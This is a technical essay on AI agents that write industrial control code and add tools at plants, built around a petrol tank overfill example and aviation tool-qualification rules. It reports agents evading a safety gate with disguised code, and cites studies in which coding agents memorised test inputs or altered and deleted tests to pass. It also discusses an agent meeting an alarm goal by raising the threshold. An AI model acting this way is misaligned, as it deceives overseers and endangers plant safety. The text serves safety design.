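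Some attacks succeeded. Disguised code could get past the search for dangerous constructs, and the simulator did not reproduce every feature of the devices. Code can also bypass the gate, because a tool that scans the agent's files can run one of them before anyone reviews it. The team left this path open for now to keep the agent efficient. Such a barrier would not have met the FAA's former rules for user-modifiable software, which required it to withstand deliberate breaches.

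Two of the gaps that the researchers consider the operator's responsibility would matter in a plant. The first concerns devices for which the operator has set no limits. Wang and colleagues describe a design that holds any script using such a device for manual review, but in their list of tested boundaries, undeclared channels pass. A plant that copied the gate would have to check which of these its own version does, because forgetting to declare a valve is an ordinary mistake.

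The other gap is that the gate stores its approvals and does not recheck scripts when the limits change. If the petrol company lowered a tank's safe limit from 9.0 m to 8.6 m, a script approved under the old limit could still run until someone cancelled the approval by hand.

### Code for industrial controllers

More projects have tried to generate programs for programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the ordinary controllers of factories and process plants. Two early ones, LLM4PLC and Agents4PLC, date from 2024. LLM4PLC had a person guide the process and returned errors to the language model from a compiler and a model checker, which explores a program's possible states to see whether a stated property can fail. Agents4PLC replaced the person with several agents that planned, wrote and verified the code.

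*Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025), from the manufacturer ABB, turns written descriptions of plants into function block diagrams. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for adding code to existing projects, built with engineers from the robot maker KUKA. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes a programming assistant that uses information about the plant it is programming, and gives the results of the two early systems.

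| System | Tasks | Checks | Result | Run on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | Programs for a manufacturing testbed | Compiler, grammar checker, model checker, user's guidance | Success rose from 47% to 72% | Testbed |
| Agents4PLC | 16 easy, 7 medium | Syntax checks, model checker | 68% of easy, 42.3% of medium | Software |
| Spec2Control | 65 cases from 10 plant descriptions | Another language-model call, engineer's supervision | 98.6% of control connections correct | ABB tools and an open-source editor |
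| SemaPLC | 117 separate programs, 65 additions to projects | Review against the specification, compiler, live tests | 72.6% of programs passed; additions scored 52.2 out of 100 | PLC runtime software |
| Plant-aware assistant | One demonstration | Compiler, engineer's approval | No success rate yet | Mitsubishi controller and a sorting machine |

These results measure different things, so the system with the highest figure is not necessarily the best. Agents4PLC's results are the hardest to rely on. *AutoPLC* (2024), which describes a rival system, reports that they could not be reproduced because too few details were public. PLC engineers who audited a 117-task version of the Agents4PLC benchmark for Tu and colleagues found faults in the scoring criteria of 43 tasks.

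Spec2Control's 98.6% accuracy is measured per connection. In one of its examples, a level sensor must allow acid into a fertiliser reactor only while the reactor is between 20% and 90% full. The diagram for that part of the plant has 32 connections. If each had a 98.6% chance of being right and errors were independent, the whole diagram would be right only 64% of the time. In practice the errors probably cluster, so more diagrams would be entirely right. Koziolek and colleagues still expect an engineer to correct and test each diagram before anyone loads it, and they estimate the system could save 94% to 96% of the labour.

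The language model in Spec2Control selects blocks from a tested library rather than writing its own. It connects them and sets their values, and ordinary software then draws the diagram. The model therefore works within limits much like those of a limited variability language, although the target is an ordinary control system.

SemaPLC found that methods with similar scores on program structure differed sharply in how their programs behaved. Its 65 project tasks come from the same ten plant descriptions as Spec2Control's cases, but it scores each finished program by comparing its behavior with that of a hidden reference program. SemaPLC's own method averaged 52.2 across seven language models, and the best competing method averaged 31.4.

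SemaPLC also enforces a rule that resembles the certified baseline. Any edit, however small, cancels all earlier test results, and the system accepts a program only when recorded results exist for that exact version. SemaPLC allows at most two repairs for each type of check. If the program still fails, SemaPLC reports the task as incomplete. In a trial with one language model, adding the checks one after another raised the score from 23.1 to 54.1.

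The pass mark for the 117 separate programs is less strict, requiring a model checker to confirm at least 80% of a program's properties. A program for the petrol tank's overfill trip could therefore pass with four of five properties confirmed, even if the unconfirmed one was that pressing reset must not open the valve while the tank is too full. That threshold is reasonable for comparing research systems, but a safety function would have to satisfy all five.

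### Testing with the plant in the loop

SemaPLC's live tests feed chosen readings to the program and observe its outputs. In a real plant, the outputs also change the next readings. Suppose an agent writes a version of the tank script that reopens the valve whenever the forecast is longer than five minutes. A test that feeds it a steadily rising level would show the valve closing correctly. On the real tank, closing the valve stops the rise, the forecast becomes infinite, and the script opens the valve again. The script would keep opening and closing the valve, letting in a little more petrol each time.

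*PLCWorld*, a benchmark published in October 2026, tests for such faults by connecting each generated program to a simulated plant. Its review of earlier work mentions one physical demonstration by LLM4PLC, in which a program handled real objects.

Kersting and Benndorf also used a real machine, which moves chrome, red and black metal discs along a conveyor belt, can put inserts into them, and sorts them into boxes. They gave the assistant the list of sensors and actuators, the names that existing programs used, and parts of those programs. They also had to explain where the magazines of discs stood and the order of the actuators along the belt, because the lists did not describe the physical layout.

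The assistant has four levels of access: giving advice, writing code, compiling it and loading it onto the controller. The engineer must trigger each compilation and confirm each loading. In the demonstration, an engineer asked for a sequence of five discs, compiled the program, asked a follow-up question about black discs, compiled again and loaded the result. When loading it, the engineer chose to erase the controller's stored values. This was harmless on a sorting machine, but on a controller that also ran an overfill trip, it could erase the record that the trip had operated, and the valve might reopen.

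Compilation shows only that the controller can run the program. Kersting and Benndorf plan a proper evaluation, which they expect to require hardware tests or expert review.

KUKA has built SemaPLC into iiQWorks, its software for developing controller programs, and reports that several internal projects saved an average of 45% in development time. The figure does not cover faults. ABB is adding Spec2Control to its commercial engineering tools. Kersting and Benndorf report that Siemens offers an assistant that can write, compile and load code, and they note that such products lack controlled evaluations.

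### A proof about a model of the plant

An agent can also leave the hardest part of the design to a conventional solver. *From Natural Language to Certified H-infinity Controllers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called S2C, in which language-model agents turn a written request into numerical targets and the solver looks for a controller that meets them. The controller is a short formula that multiplies each measured quantity by a fixed number and adds the results to get a command.

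The solver's answer comes with a certificate, a mathematical proof of two facts about the plant model. The model settles down after a disturbance, and

size of the effect < γ × size of the disturbance

where the sizes are totals over the whole response and γ (gamma) is the proven limit. A smaller γ means that disturbances have less effect.

Suppose a pump keeps a tank near its target level by removing 0.5 cm a minute for every centimetre of excess. In this model, any γ above 2 is a valid limit. If an unexpected inflow raises the level by 2 cm a minute, the level settles 4 cm above the target, where the pump removes petrol as fast as it arrives. But if the real pump can remove only 1 cm a minute, the level keeps rising by 1 cm a minute until the tank overflows. The proof is correct for the model, which assumed the pump could remove petrol at any rate.

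S2C's models leave out this kind of limit. They are linear and assume that the plant's physical values are known exactly and that the controller can measure everything it needs. Li and colleagues tested the system on 14 standard problems, including models of aircraft and a reactor, but not on hardware. S2C stabilised all 14, whereas a single attempt at each problem without revision stabilised 57%.

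In one example, the user wanted the response to overshoot its final value by less than 10%. The first design overshot by 93.9%. The sixth overshot by 34.2%, and the agents recommended accepting it. Its certificate was valid because the proof does not cover overshoot. In a petrol tank, overshooting the final level could cause a spill.

The agents can also loosen the targets when the solver finds no solution. A certificate may then prove a weaker property than the user asked for, so someone has to compare the proven property with the original request.

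Other systems rely on simulation without such a proof. In Wang, Li and colleagues' *AI Control Scientist* (2026), agents write a controller, check it for errors in syntax and control theory, and tune it in simulation. Some of S2C's developers took a similar approach to machines that wind thin film between rollers. In *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), every change that an agent proposes must first pass a simulation. Errors in the film's tension fell by 55.7% in one scenario. A second simulation with different physical values stood in for the real machine in these tests, although the abstract mentions a laboratory machine. Trials on hardware are still to come.

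In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) tested an agent on real equipment, a small laboratory rig with two heaters. The agent chose heater settings instead of writing a program, and it performed about as well as a conventional controller. A simulation checked each choice, and if the agent found no valid one within a set number of attempts, a fallback or a human operator was to take over. This approach leaves no new code to maintain, but the plant depends on the agent the whole time the plant is running.

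### The distance to a safety-certified installation

None of these projects claims approval for a safety function. "Certified" in S2C's title refers to the mathematical proof, which no independent body has assessed as part of an installation.

| System | Main means of safety | What a safety function would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Ion-trap gate | Confinement, with human approval for sensitive operations | A gate and simulator built to the required assurance level, and no way around them |
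| Spec2Control | Restricted set of blocks, with an engineer's supervision | Tests of behaviour against the safety requirements |
| SemaPLC | Tests tied to the exact version | Every safety property confirmed, and tests that do not depend on the agent's reading of the request |
| LLM4PLC and Agents4PLC | Proof of chosen properties, plus a user's guidance in LLM4PLC | A complete and correct list of properties |
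| Plant-aware assistant | Human approval | Evidence that the programs behave correctly |
| S2C | Proof | A model with real limits and uncertainties, and trials on hardware |

The systems closest to everyday industrial use may not be the closest to certification. KUKA's engineers can save time with agent-written code even when they have to correct it, and ordinary control programs do not need the evidence that a safety function does. The ion-trap gate would be the furthest from certification, because the gate itself would become safety equipment. Its simulator would need to be more accurate than Wang and colleagues claim, as they describe its behaviour as only approximately correct.

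A small program in a restricted language is a more realistic first step. If an agent wrote the petrol tank's overfill trip from ready-made blocks, an engineer could run the same 32 tests as for a colleague's version, and the result would be just as conclusive. The tests would still not reveal a gap in the specification.

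## Which permissions can pass from human users to agents that add tools

If an agent writes the petrol tank's overfill trip, an engineer can test the program completely and decide whether to load it, and the agent's part then ends. An agent with permission to add tools has a more lasting influence because its code stays on the system for people and other agents to call. Under the adapted policy, the petrol company lets its engineers add scripts to the ordinary controller within an approved boundary. The company now has to decide whether an agent may add them on the same terms.

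### How an added tool differs from a single action

Suppose an agent asks to close the inlet valve of tank 3. An operator can look at the tank, approve or refuse, and see the result two minutes later. If the agent instead asks to add a tool that closes inlet valves, the operator's approval covers every later call, including calls in situations nobody has foreseen.

Later callers may also have much less information about the tool than its author did. An agent on the night shift might pick it from a list based on its name and a one-line description.

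Two tools that work safely on their own can be dangerous when connected. Suppose one agent writes a tool that prepares tank levels for a monthly report. When a gauge stops sending readings, the tool repeats the last one so that the chart has no gaps. Another agent writes a version of the overflow forecast that sounds an alarm if the readings stop. A third agent then feeds the report tool's levels into the forecast because their format is tidier. The next time a gauge fails, the forecast receives the same level repeatedly, calculates that the tank isn't filling, and leaves the valve open without sounding the alarm.

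Reviewers could look for such problems by checking every pair of tools:

number of pairs = n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

Fifty tools make 1,225 pairs. At five minutes a pair, checking them would take about 102 hours, or nearly 13 working days. Some faults occur only with three tools, and checking all 19,600 groups of three at the same rate would take more than 200 working days. The company can avoid most of this work by recording which other tools each tool may call and having the controller block all other calls. Reviewers then need to check only the recorded connections.

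The company's terms for engineers rest on five assumptions:

1. The boundary holds whoever writes the code.
2. Whoever adds a tool answers for checking it.
3. Authors add few enough tools for someone to review them.
4. Faults in different tools are independent.
5. The author wants what the company wants.

### A boundary that holds against its author

Some boundaries work only because engineers cooperate. An engineer who understands why the manual forbids writing to certain memory addresses will usually comply. An agent trying to finish a task may test dozens of methods in a minute and use whichever works, without intending to break a rule.

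The aircraft rules required a barrier to withstand deliberate attempts to breach it, so a barrier that meets them protects as well against an agent as against a human user. The ion-trap gate does not meet that standard. Wang and colleagues found that every script that evaded the gate reached a device indirectly, while none of the ordinary calibration scripts did. They therefore propose listing the forms of code the gate allows instead of those it forbids.

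An engineer's account may have permission to edit the file that stores the valve limits, even if the engineer has never opened it. An agent that runs under that account would have the same permission, so the agent needs its own account, which lets it propose tools but not change the limits, the approvals or the logs.

### Who answers for the tool

An airline that modified its own software was responsible for verifying it. An agent can carry out checks, but nobody can dismiss it, sue it or take away its licence if the checks are poor. Someone at the company must therefore accept responsibility, and know enough about the tool to do so honestly.

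DO-330, the aviation standard for software tools, usefully separates the duties of a tool's user from those of its developer (Pothon, 2013, *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*). The user states what the tool must do, and the developer designs, writes and tests it. The user then installs the tool where it will run and tests it there. The user also has to check that the stated requirements are complete and relevant, and that the tool meets the user's actual needs, including any the requirements omit.

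At the petrol company, an agent could do the developer's work. An engineer would still decide what the overflow script should do when a gauge sticks, and would test the finished script with the plant's own gauge and valve. This keeps a person responsible for the requirement, since earlier examples had errors in their requirements that no test revealed. But it works only if the engineer has time to do this for each tool.

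### Fifty tools in two and a half days

Suppose the company can spare 150 reviewer-days a year, and a proper review takes three days. Then

tools per year = reviewer-days ÷ days per review = 150 ÷ 3 = 50

Engineers who together write about one tool a week stay within this limit. An agent that adds 20 tools a day uses up a year's reviews in two and a half days. Over 250 working days it would write 5,000 tools, and the company would need 100 times as much review time. The company's current reviewers could spend about 14 minutes on each tool instead of three days.

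These figures are invented, but the mismatch remains even if they change a lot. If a review took only half a day, the reviewers could handle 300 tools a year, and the agent would supply that many in 15 days. The earlier formula for net value does not show this problem because it subtracts the cost of each review but assumes that a reviewer is always available.

Tools already in service also have to be rechecked. If this takes half a day per tool each year, 300 tools use up all 150 days and leave no time for new ones. If every tool expires after two years, the company can keep about 75 in service and add 37 or 38 a year.

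Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, propose that people review evidence about the code instead of the code itself. A person would approve a contract before an agent writes anything. For each requirement, the contract lists claims that testers could prove false and the evidence needed before the agent's program is released. The contract's length depends on the number of requirements and risks, so the program can grow without making the contract longer.

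That would help with a large program that has few requirements, but added tools are often small programs with many. The tank script has only ten lines, and most of a three-day review would be spent working out what it should do if the gauge sticks, the valve jams or a second delivery starts early. If agents added twenty tools a day, each one would need a new contract.

### When agents also write the tests

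A company could try to escape the limit by having agents do the checking. Sion and April tested how well this works on three small Python services, which handled documents and payments, room bookings, and equipment loans. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote each service from a specification, together with its own tests, and repeated this five times. The researchers also had a correct version of each service and 46 altered versions, each with one deliberate fault, and measured how many of these faults different sets of tests caught.

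| Who wrote the tests | Faults caught |
|---|---|
| The agent that wrote the program | 85.1% |
| The same model in a fresh session, from the specification alone | 90.6% |
| The same model in a fresh session, from the specification and the program together | 93.7% |
| The same model in a fresh session, from the specification first and the program afterwards | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5, from the specification first and the program afterwards | 85.1% |

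The agent's programs passed every hidden test in all 15 runs, but its own tests didn't cover everything they should have. For example, it correctly linked each payment's identifying key to the customer, but never tested that link. When the researchers linked the key to the login session instead, all the agent's tests still passed, even though a customer who logged in again and retried a payment could have paid twice.

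A missing test does little harm if the code is right and someone uses it only once. But an added tool stays in service, and the next agent to edit it will rely on its existing tests to find out whether the edit broke anything.

Checking by a fresh session is therefore worth having, but it makes work for people. When the checking agent worked from the specification alone, it raised at least one question about the specification's meaning in 91.1% of runs, and a person who knows the plant would have to answer. The checks also rejected correct programs, often because the researchers' own test software ran some tests wrongly. Even after the researchers allowed for that error, the most thorough checks rejected eight of the 15 correct programs. If that rate held for 20 tools a day, someone would have to settle about 11 disputes a day.

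The study covered three small services and one model that wrote programs, so the rates could be quite different for control code. Engineers at a plant would also have to test the code against the behaviour of pumps and gauges, which a specification may describe badly.

Agents can also write proofs, but a proof, like S2C's certificates, covers only the property it states. An agent might correctly prove that the tank script never sends two closing commands within a minute, but this would not show that the script handles a stuck gauge safely. An agent that overlooked a stuck gauge when writing the script may also overlook it when listing the properties to prove.

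### One author's habits in every tool

When ten engineers write tools, one may forget that gauges can stick, but another may remember. An agent that fails to account for stuck gauges may make the same mistake in every tool it writes.

This matters most when one tool is supposed to back up another. Suppose the company adds a second tool to watch the forecast, and each of the two has a 1% chance of mishandling a stuck gauge. If the faults are independent, the chance that both mishandle it is 1 in 10,000. If the same agent wrote both and tends to overlook stuck gauges, the chance could be as high as 1 in 100, in which case the backup would add no protection against a stuck gauge.

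Mistakes made by different people are not fully independent either. Sion and April cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately developed versions of a program failed in correlated ways. People who write and review code also share textbooks, manuals and incorrect drawings of the plant.

There is only weak evidence that using models from two suppliers makes agent-written tools more independent. In Sion and April's study, 13 faults were easier for the Claude checker to catch than for the GPT-5.5 checker, and none was easier for GPT-5.5. The study compared only one pair of models, and GPT-5.5 may have been worse at the task. It also could not show whether two sessions of the same model share misunderstandings, because the agent never misread a specification when it wrote a program. For now, the company should not count two agent-written tools as independent safeguards. The overfill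 trip needs its own gauge and valve, and a complete test specified by a person.

One advantage of a shared fault is that finding it once can lead to every copy. If a reviewer discovers that the agent mishandled a stuck gauge, the company can check everything the same model wrote under similar instructions, but only if it recorded which model wrote each tool.

### What the agent is trying to achieve

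An engineer who works beside a petrol tank has good reasons to prevent a spill. But an agent works towards the goals set by its training and instructions, which may only roughly match what the company wants. For example, an agent told to reduce the number of high-level alarms could do so by raising the alarm level from 8.7 m to 8.9 m.

Sion and April discuss two studies in which coding agents passed tests without doing the intended task. Zhao and colleagues showed agents some tests and hid others. Leading agents passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones that combined several features, and some of their programs had memorised the visible inputs. In ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues set tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, so an agent could pass only by taking a shortcut. Agents often changed the tests or got around them, and some deleted them.

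Sion and April saw no such behaviour in their study. They think a strong model and precise specifications may have prevented it, and note that the earlier reports involved larger tasks or stronger pressure to pass. This evidence doesn't show how often agents would behave this way in a plant, but a company that relies partly on its engineers' good sense has no comparable reason to rely on an agent's.

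The company can arrange the work so that less depends on the agent's aims. Sion and April recommend hiding the acceptance tests from the agent that writes the program. If a test fails, the agent learns which input caused the failure and what went wrong, but not how the test works. The writing agent should also be unable to start, configure or stop the agent that checks the program, and nobody should reward the checking agent for letting programs through. For the tank, the company would replay deliveries that the writing agent had never seen, including some in which the gauge stuck.

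### An author or a development tool?

Aviation certifiers have long had to decide when they can trust code that another program produced. In chapter 9 of its former guidelines, the FAA gave three questions for deciding whether a tool needs qualification:

1. Could the tool put an error into the airborne software, or miss one that is already there?
2. Will its output go without confirmation by another verification activity?
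3. Does it eliminate, reduce or automate a process that the software standard requires?

Under the aviation rule, a tool needed qualification only if it could introduce an error, it automated part of the work and nobody confirmed its output. Suppose an agent writes the overfill trip and an engineer runs the 32 tests. The agent could introduce an error and it automates the programming, but the engineer confirms the result. By analogy, the agent needs no qualification, and the company can treat it as an author whose work someone checks. If the agent adds 20 tools a day and nobody checks them separately, it meets all three conditions and would need qualification as a development tool.

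It would then probably fail. DO-178B, the standard behind the chapter, allowed qualification only for deterministic tools, and the FAA described two readings of "deterministic". On the restrictive reading, the same input must always give the same output. The FAA considered this too strict for many tools and would accept a tool whose output varied if the applicant could show that every possible variation was correct. Its example was a diagram editor that stored its data in an order the user could not control. But the FAA kept the restrictive reading for any tool that affects the final program in the aircraft.

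An agent that writes control code affects the final program, and language models often respond differently to the same request. Even the more generous reading would not help much, because the company would need a complete check, such as the 32 tests, to show that every possible version of the overfill trip was correct. It could then apply that check to whichever version the agent produced, and the agent would no longer need qualification.

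If an applicant relied on one tool to both write and test code, the FAA wanted that tool to meet the same assurance level as the airborne software, unless neither function's output could affect the other's. An agent that does both jobs might satisfy that condition if its checking session sees only the specification, but not if the session also reads the program. In Sion and April's study, the checker caught more faults when it read the program after the specification, so the arrangement that finds the most faults is also harder to qualify.

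The FAA withdrew chapter 9 in 2018 with the rest of that material, so the chapter shows how certifiers reasoned but is not current policy. The FAA's current advisory circular, *AC 20-115D*, recognises DO-330. The central rule has stayed much the same. According to *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an explanatory paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group with no regulatory power, a tool needs no qualification if someone verifies its output independently, or if nobody uses it to show that the software meets an objective.

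DO-330 has five levels for tools that need qualification, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. LDRA's *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification*, a vendor's briefing, gives the level for each kind of tool. The table applies those levels to an agent.

| What the agent does | Level A software | Level B software | Level C software | Level D software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes code that nobody else verifies | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
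| Checks code, and its result also replaces other checks or development steps | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Checks code, and its result replaces only that check | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

TQL-1 has 76 objectives and TQL-5 has 14, because a tool that writes code can create an error, while a checking tool can only miss an existing one. At TQL-5, the applicant needs no evidence of how the tool's makers developed it. An agent is therefore much more likely to qualify as a checker than as an author, although the applicant would still have to show that it reliably meets the requirements for that check.

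According to Pothon, a tool's requirements must describe all its functions from TQL-4 upwards. It is hard to see how anyone could write such requirements for a general-purpose language model. Even under the older rules, conventional tools had trouble qualifying. Kornecki, Brixius and colleagues (2007), in *Assessment of Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems*, found only a short list of qualified development tools, and industry told them that qualification was technically difficult and made little business sense. The researchers also lacked the source code and development records of the commercial tools they tried. A plant that rents access to a commercial language model is likely to lack them too.

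Qualification would not last long either. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) compares the rules for aviation tools with the governance of AI. It explains that under DO-330, an applicant can reuse a qualified tool without further work only if its version, requirements, records and operating environment all stay the same. If the tool changes, the applicant must analyse the impact and renew any evidence the change affects. Engineers can often trace which functions a changed line of ordinary software affects, but a new version of a language model may change any of its answers, so the analysis might have to cover everything.

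For code that can cause serious harm, the company is better off treating the agent as an author. It then doesn't have to prove anything about the model, but someone must verify each tool, which again limits the company to 50 tools a year.

### Terms on which an agent may add tools

Security agencies have also begun to advise plants on AI. In 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partners in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and run physical equipment. The agencies warn that owners and operators of this equipment must manage AI's risks, including bypassed safety processes and plant models that drift over time.

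Drift can make a tool unsafe even if nobody edits it. Suppose an agent's forecasting tool assumes that the level rises 2 cm a minute, based on the delivery pump's usual rate instead of a measured one. Closing the valve takes two minutes, and the tool starts closing it with 10 cm to go, which allows five. If the company installs a faster pump that raises the level 5 cm a minute, the same 10 cm allows only two minutes, which leaves no margin.

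Forbidding agents to add tools would avoid this kind of fault, and agents could still write code for a single task and delete it afterwards. But if an agent wrote new forecasting code for each of 200 deliveries a year, and 1% of the versions had a harmful fault, the company could expect two faulty forecasts a year. Nobody would have time to review all 200 versions, but a single stored version could go through a three-day review and then serve every delivery. A ban still makes sense for the controller's firmware, the boundary and the overfill trip, where the company can't accept code that changes without a full review.

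An unrestricted policy suits the office computer that holds copies of last month's readings. When engineers wrote the code, the main danger was that the night shift would gradually come to rely on an unofficial forecast. An agent could connect the same forecast to the live controller in seconds, so the company should let data flow from the plant to the office computer but block anything from coming back. People could still act on the forecast, so they need to know that nobody has reviewed it.

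On the ordinary controller, the adapted policy can work for agents if the company adds terms that matter less for engineers who write a few tools a month.

Every tool needs a named human owner who has agreed to be responsible for it. The owner approves the requirement before the agent writes the code, and is accountable for the review. When the owner leaves, someone else must accept the tool or the company withdraws it. The company should also limit how many tools it accepts, since an owner who approves 20 a day cannot have checked them. With 150 reviewer-days, the limit is about one tool a week for the whole depot, including the engineers' own tools.

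For each tool, the company should record the person who asked for it, the model and its version, the instructions, the tests, the reviewer, and every other tool that it calls or that calls it. Without a record of those calls, nobody could have noticed that the forecast was taking its levels from the report tool.

Approval of a tool should expire unless the owner renews it. The expiry date could depend on how fast the plant changes, and a new pump or a lower safe limit should end the approval immediately. The ion-trap gate's automatic approvals had no such rule. Operators may need a tool for a rare fault after months of disuse, as at Fermilab, so the owner should get a warning a month before the approval expires. Approval should never expire during a delivery, because the tool may be the only thing set to close the valve.

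Finally, any operator must be able to revoke a tool immediately. Other tools that call it must then stop or fall back to a safe state too, because otherwise they may keep using an old reading. The company should test this before an emergency, for instance by revoking a tool between deliveries and watching what the tools that call it do.

The table shows which of the engineers' permissions could pass to an agent on these terms.

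| Permission | Can an agent have it? |
|---|---|
| Analyse copies of old readings with any code | Yes, if nothing it writes can reach the live system |
| Choose among sets of settings that the manufacturer has verified | Yes, if certified code rejects any other combination |
| Add a script that requests valve closures | Yes, if the boundary resists deliberate breach and the tool has an owner, a review and an expiry date |
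| Connect one tool to another | Only if a reviewer has approved the connection |
| Build a safety function from approved blocks | Only as a draft, which a person tests completely and loads |
| Approve or renew tools, or change the limits on them | No |

The last permission has to stay with people because the others depend on it. If an agent could renew its own tools, nobody would have to look at them again, and if it could change the limits, they would be only as reliable as the agent.
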